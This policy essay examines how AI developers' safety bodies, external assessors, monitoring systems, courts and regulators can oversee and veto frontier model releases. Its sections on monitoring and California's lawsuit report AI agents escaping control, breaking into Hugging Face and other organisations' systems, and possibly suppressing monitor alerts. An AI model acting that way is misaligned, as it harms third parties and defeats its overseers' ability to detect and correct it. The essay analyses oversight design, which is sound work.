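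Apollo has different terms. It can look at code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a stated security concern is the real reason.

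Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. Under Apollo's rules on conversations with staff, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish something important it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to describe the limits of the work an essential part of the deal. This freedom gives OpenAI a reason to share information, since a long list of refusals would make OpenAI look bad even if the report contained no damaging evidence.

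### Does this meet the September promise?

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce has good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, so its statement is better evidence than a rival's complaint would be.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who reads only formal documents may never learn that engineers have been telling each other for weeks that a monitor doesn't work.

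OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Caution is reasonable in a first trial because an outsider with full access could accidentally leak valuable secrets. But OpenAI promised more than this in September. It has also cited the new programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which might let it claim success by a lower standard.

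METR's part is also narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of bad behaviour. thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. In October, METR wrote that assessors studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

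thezvi, who welcomes the programme overall, raises what may be the most important objection for a safety body. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could report that a model behaves well and never notice that staff had started using it before anyone approved it. Internal audit would normally cover this, if OpenAI had an effective one. Transluce's planned study in 2027 should come closer, because it will look at how test results inform release decisions.

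Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors investigate. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports this concern. OpenAI chose its four assessors and decides whether they return. Even an unpaid assessor may want to be invited back, particularly if its research depends on access that only a few companies can offer. These four won't necessarily hide anything, and their right to publish refusals is a real protection, but having an outside body choose the assessors would remove the temptation to do so.

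The same questions apply to Anthropic's programme. Employee-level access would be a big improvement on OpenAI's terms if assessors can choose whom they talk to, read ordinary internal messages, and report what they find to someone who can stop a model.

### When the evidence changes after approval

A safety body's approval depends on claims that may later turn out to be false. For example, the body might approve a model for internal use because the model has no internet access and software monitors everything it does. If the model gets online a month later, the first claim was wrong, and the body should hear about it before the developers decide what to do next.

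The safety body could write the claims into the approval. Any alert that contradicted a claim would automatically suspend the approval, and the developers would need a new approval to continue. A suspension could cover only the affected tool or group of users, so that a small fault didn't shut down everything. The body could set the limits in advance, as data monitoring committees do in medicine.

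This depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding tool, Codex. According to Business Today, probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read the model's reasoning and check its tool use, and AI investigators can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

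OpenAI claims that this system sends alerts quickly. In its replay of the Hugging Face attack, the first alert came about half an hour after the agents escaped, though a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to spot. Detection times will also look better than they are if agents suppress some alerts, because those cases will have no detection time to count.

The alerts go to human responders and OpenAI's security team. Security staff may well be separate from the researchers who train the models, but they still work for the same chief executive. No public account lists the SSC or its staff among the recipients. The committee could perhaps get the alerts through its right to safety information, but requesting reports is much slower than receiving the alerts directly.

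Sending every alert to a committee of directors would not work either. Suppose the company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day, ten of them dangerous. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 1,000 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. The directors can't read all of these, so somebody has to sort them first, and whoever does that largely decides what the directors know.

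The safety body could check the sorting instead. Say the responders wrongly dismiss five of the nine real alerts each day. If the body's staff re-examined a random tenth of the dismissed alerts, they would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five on a given day (1 − 0.9⁵), and about a 97% chance over a week. They would read around 100 alerts a day, which a few people could manage with good software. The most serious alerts could go to the body's staff and the responders at the same time.

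The monitoring OpenAI described covers training, evaluations and internal coding. A body that has approved a public release would also need reports from outside the company, such as customer complaints, findings by independent researchers, and attacks carried out using the model. Otherwise it might withdraw a model from 50 engineers over a fault but not hear about the same fault affecting millions of users.

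### How employees can reach the body

Software can't report everything. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If they had also been able to send their warning to the SSC, the committee could have asked for an explanation in time to act on it.

Schuett suggests that employees could take such concerns to internal audit. He imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power and whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Auditors don't report to the research lead, so the engineer might find them easier to trust than another manager. They also work inside the company, so the engineer could show them confidential evidence without leaking it. They could take the case to the board and advise the engineer on protection. But if managers have captured internal audit, an employee who confides in the auditors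 could end up worse off than one who said nothing.

The embedded assessors are a poor substitute at OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets, but a worried researcher would probably see this rule as a reason to keep quiet.

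OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in some way during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have since argued that the terms for the new assessors make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them. Even so, their former colleagues might reasonably conclude that talking to outsiders about safety could damage their careers.

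Even a little fear among staff can keep a lot of information from the safety body. Suppose that ten people know about a fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one reports it. If fear halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. When only two people know, as may happen with a small research project, it falls from 19% to about 10%. But people don't decide independently, because one dismissal can discourage a whole team from reporting.

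A better channel would let any employee contact a named person on the safety body's staff without telling a manager first. The company's confidentiality agreements would have to explicitly allow this. The body should also hear from safety staff who resign, since they have less to lose, and it should know before the company dismisses anyone who has reported a concern.

Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may come from people with a grudge, so the body must be able to check a claim quietly, by reading the logs or running a test, before it delays anything. If it has no staff to do this, it will have to ask managers to investigate, and they may soon work out who complained.

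## What could stop a developer from overruling the safety body?

A chief executive may decide to go ahead with a release even though the safety body has refused to sign off. Whether anyone can stop this depends largely on where the body gets its power. The table ranks five sources of power from weakest to strongest and gives rough estimates of how fast each could change.

| Source of the power | Who can change it | How fast | Who can sue if the company ignores it |
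|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers, sometimes with the board's approval | Days or weeks | Usually nobody, unless a law makes the company follow its own policy |
| Board resolution | The board | A day | Shareholders or, for a charity, the attorney general |
| Contract | Both parties together | Days or weeks | Either party |
| Agreement with a state | The company and the state together | Weeks or months | The state |
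| Statute | The legislature | Months or years | Whoever the statute names, often only the attorney general |

The safeguards further down the table require more people with no stake in the launch to agree to a change. But even a statute may not stop a release in time. A company can launch a model in an afternoon, so someone who learns on Friday that the safety body refused sign-off would need an emergency court order over the weekend. Winning in court later might lead to fines or force the company to withdraw the model, but the company couldn't recover weights that people had already downloaded.

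Legal power also can't make people stay, as OpenAI's directors learned after they dismissed Altman in 2023.

### Promises a company can rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company's explanation that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" with competitors "blazing ahead".

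This reasoning has some merit. In the earlier calculation, the risk at which a company should stop a model roughly doubled if half the harm would happen anyway. But the new condition goes further. At most one developer can have a significant lead at a time, so if every company adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time.

Mark takes the episode as evidence that competition prevents safety, because a company that spends longer on safety launches later and may lose customers and investors. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly by withholding Mythos, but she objects more broadly to relying on a few executives' discretion, even when they use it well. Anthropic and its critics seem to agree that a company is unlikely to keep a promise it made alone while it is racing competitors.

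Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes like this one, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody had to overrule a safety body. A safety body that gets its power from a policy can therefore lose that power without anyone breaking a rule.

OpenAI has kept some of its stronger promises in a document with less legal force. Not For Private Gain lists several commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* that are missing from the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, including one to stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical threshold. But OpenAI can be fined for breaking the newer framework, because it wrote that one to comply with California's law.

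Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to the White House accord of September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. If all six kept to it, none would fall behind the others by being careful, which addresses part of Anthropic's complaint. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company that left it would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

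### When the same people sign for both sides

A board resolution protects a safety body better than a policy does because managers can't change it alone. But directors can act quickly. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit set out the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in a single written consent, which they all signed in September 2024. They could presumably withdraw those powers the same way, although they would now have to notify California's attorney general first.

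A contract should be safer still, since neither party can change it alone. OpenAI's committee gets its approval right from a contract between the Foundation and the company. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also appear to sit on the company's board. If the company wanted to weaken the committee, nearly the same people would negotiate for both sides and decide whether the Foundation should sue over a breach.

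The contract may also come under pressure when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will remain in force after the sale. Otherwise, new shareholders might buy in without knowing that a committee can halt the company's most valuable product, and then press the directors to change the contract's terms.

A developer could fix much of this by giving an independent charity or university the right to enforce the contract. That organisation would need to learn about a refusal immediately and have enough money for a lawsuit. It should also have no business ties to the developer, since a partner that depends on the company's models may prefer to keep quiet.

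### A state as the other party

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), neither OpenAI nor the state can end the agreement alone. The state doesn't sell models or own shares in OpenAI, so it is less likely than the Foundation's directors to agree to a weaker committee to help a launch. But it still has some financial interest in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment has helped turn California's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, and about half of the industry's venture funding in the state is linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

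An attorney general also has many other cases, and a successor might care less about this one. People outside the government can only ask for action. For example, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to examine whether the Foundation's governance and compliance with the memorandum protect against conflicts of interest. It wanted this done before OpenAI lists its shares, but the memorandum gives it no right to sue if he declines.

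### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but not for breach of the memorandum. He claimed under the state's unfair competition law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also claimed that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that such tests could do more harm to companies, government bodies and people online than good to society.

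The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

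The complaint's introduction attributes these failures to OpenAI's culture, without discussing whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about them. It also treats the Foundation and the company as one defendant, "OpenAI". The Foundation could therefore face penalties for incidents at the company it is supposed to oversee. That risk might make its directors stricter, but it could also make them reluctant to disclose what the committee knew.

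California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, even a government with subpoena powers struggled to get a full list of incidents, and a committee of part-time directors might do no better. OpenAI might reply that some details would help hackers, or that it had a legal right to withhold them.

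The state's allegations are unproven. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misbehaving models. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the state is singling out OpenAI, which has some merit because Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems. But if every lab has this problem, that may be a reason for more lawsuits.

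California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, the total would be $85 million, less than 0.05% of the Foundation's roughly $200 billion stake. The total could be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost more than the penalties.

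An injunction, a court order to change how the company works, could matter more than any money the company had to pay. A judge could in principle forbid certain tests unless somebody outside the research team approved them. OpenAI couldn't rewrite that order as it can its own policies, and ignoring it would be contempt of court. But judges know little about training AI models, and the case could take years.

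Other states can bring similar cases even if they haven't negotiated anything with OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that at least eight were already suing over harm that OpenAI's chatbots had allegedly done to users. The Florida Attorney General, for example, is suing the same two OpenAI organisations under the state's consumer-protection law. These laws mostly let a state act after someone has suffered harm or heard a misleading promise, so they make overruling a safety body riskier but don't directly forbid it.

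### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53 puts pressure on large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer must publish its framework and describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require an independent audit or anyone's approval for a release. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

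Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with outside review of AI, but neither would have required developers to get approval before releasing a model. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest.

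In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act gives more power to an outside body, the European Commission. Developers of the most capable models have to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that refuse. This is effectively a veto over release in Europe. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so if officials hear about a problem late or take months to investigate, the model stays on the market.

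| Law | Independent audit | Can an outsider block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | No; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model | Yes, in Europe, through a kind of veto |
| US export controls | None | Yes, if the government uses them for this |

The last row comes from an episode that began on 12 June 2026, when the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, in effect worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes this as a government veto over releases that already exists but lacks a proper process. The government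 later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

None of these laws makes a refusal by the developer's own safety body legally binding, unless the company has promised in its SB 53 framework to wait for that body's approval. A European official could act on the body's concerns, but only after learning of them.

### Permission before release

Many proposals would move the approval to someone outside the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how a government could introduce this in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission to start, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators could then also use independent tests to decide whether a risky model may go on sale. If the tests didn't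 show that the model was acceptably safe, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Belfield would enforce oversight by controlling access to the chips that developers need. A company that refused it couldn't get enough advanced chips for a large training run. Losing access to chips would stop the company from building its next model, whereas it could treat a fine as a cost of doing business. This approach would also give great power to whoever controls the chips.

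Sexton proposes mandatory vetting before release, either by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests models that developers submit voluntarily, or by licensed private auditors. Release would come in tiers, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and, where possible, be reversible.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also use private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before each release, whether the model should go out. In the case of the unfinished hacking test, an auditor might have no danger to report,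 and the Monday release could go ahead.

### Could the industry run its own regulator?

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy a model in the United States.

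This would address the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pledge, because rivals would have to wait too. Mark makes the same argument for such a body and adds that industry funding would let it pay market salaries. Under his plan, each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency.

Giving companies seats on the board is risky if it votes on individual models. A company might vote to delay a rival's launch, or approve a doubtful model because it expects the same favour in return. Industry members could help write the general rules but stay out of decisions on particular models, and independent members should have a majority for both kinds of decision.

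*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies took money from the firms they rated. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this risk by having more public governors than industry ones. But critics worry that the public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest, which gradually move the board away from public priorities.

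One proposed remedy is to separate the safety body's funding from AI companies, as well as its staff. AI companies would not pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". They would instead fund shared testing equipment, and organisations with a public-interest record would run the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Factory audits in Gujarat support part of this plan, since auditors became much more honest when a central fund paid them.

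Mark responds to worries about capture by saying that every scheme faces this risk, including the present one, in which companies lobby in private. That is fair, but it doesn't mean the risk is equal everywhere. A regulator that gives industry votes, takes its money and borrows staff from the labs could be captured through any of these, and it could remove at least the industry votes without losing much knowledge.

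### Politics, expertise and delay

Sexton worries that the government punished Anthropic over Fable 5 because the company had fallen out with the Department of War. The memo notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a similarly capable model, faced no such order. But its source for the similarity compares the models' coding ability, which reveals little about how easily people can bypass their safeguards. The suspicion may still be right, but without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a sound safety decision or a political one.

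This kind of favouritism would be harder if the veto belonged to an office with tenured officials, published criteria and a right of appeal. A refusal could also lapse after, say, 60 days unless the office published new evidence. Private auditors would add some distance from the White House, but under the FRONTIER Act the final decision would still belong to a member of the president's cabinet. A government that can stop any model could also use that power against companies that criticise it, and no procedures entirely remove that danger.

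Expertise is probably the hardest problem to solve quickly. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that most people who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies building them. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, while Sexton wants at least $100 million. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, conflict-of-interest rules, and careers that would keep evaluators from treating the job as a step towards one at a lab. Money alone won't create an agreed science of testing, so Nguyen and colleagues would at first place only provisional confidence in test results and certify a company's processes and monitoring instead of one version of a model.

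A new regulator would also collect dangerous secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The regulator could test models on the developers' secure computers instead of keeping copies, but it would then rely more on them to provide honest access.

The Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product, while major AI releases come about 110 days apart. A 30-day review would take up more than a quarter of the time between releases. The tests could run while the company was already using the model internally, so the review might delay the launch by less than 30 days. Any delay would be much harder to defend for a small update, so the regulator would need tiers of review like those that biosafety committees use.

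Developers in other countries are also harder to bind. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) argued that companies in China are unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if American companies had to. It also argued that states can't run the kind of safety tests a national body can. OpenAI had an interest in lighter state rules, but both points are reasonable. Governments can bar unapproved foreign models from their markets, as the EU can, but this won't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights or causing an accident during training.

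Belfield proposes a treaty under which countries without certified regulation of advanced AI couldn't import the most advanced chips. He points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than for the goods that nuclear suppliers control. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough that large training runs no longer needed huge numbers of chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Countries would also have to agree to the treaty, which could take years or decades.

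### Leaving it to the companies

The alternative is to let developers manage the risk themselves. They know their models best, can change a safeguard in an afternoon, and don't have to wait for a legislature to understand a new danger. OpenAI's leaders add that distributing AI widely is safer than leaving it to a few, because society can build defences. According to the Los Angeles Times, they compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads and seat belts rather than a ban on driving.

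Cars are a precedent for this view, although Sexton lists them among the products that the United States vets before sale. American regulators don't approve new car designs. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they don't. This works fairly well because faults show up in crash reports and garages can repair them. A similar system could work for a model's common mistakes, but not for a catastrophe that happens once or for weights that nobody can recall.

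Self-management would also work better if companies paid for more of the harm their mistakes cause. In the earlier example, a builder who bore a tenth of the harm stopped only when the risk was above 9%. If successful lawsuits made it bear half, it would stop when the risk was above about 2%, close to the ideal of 1%. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters.

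Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by leaving the judgement to the company's own safety body and making it illegal to release a model the body has refused to approve. Ethics boards in American universities already have this power. Such a law would need far fewer government experts than a licensing system and would give the president no new power over particular models. It would have to protect the body's members from dismissal and guarantee their access to evidence, or a company could obey it by appointing people who never refuse.
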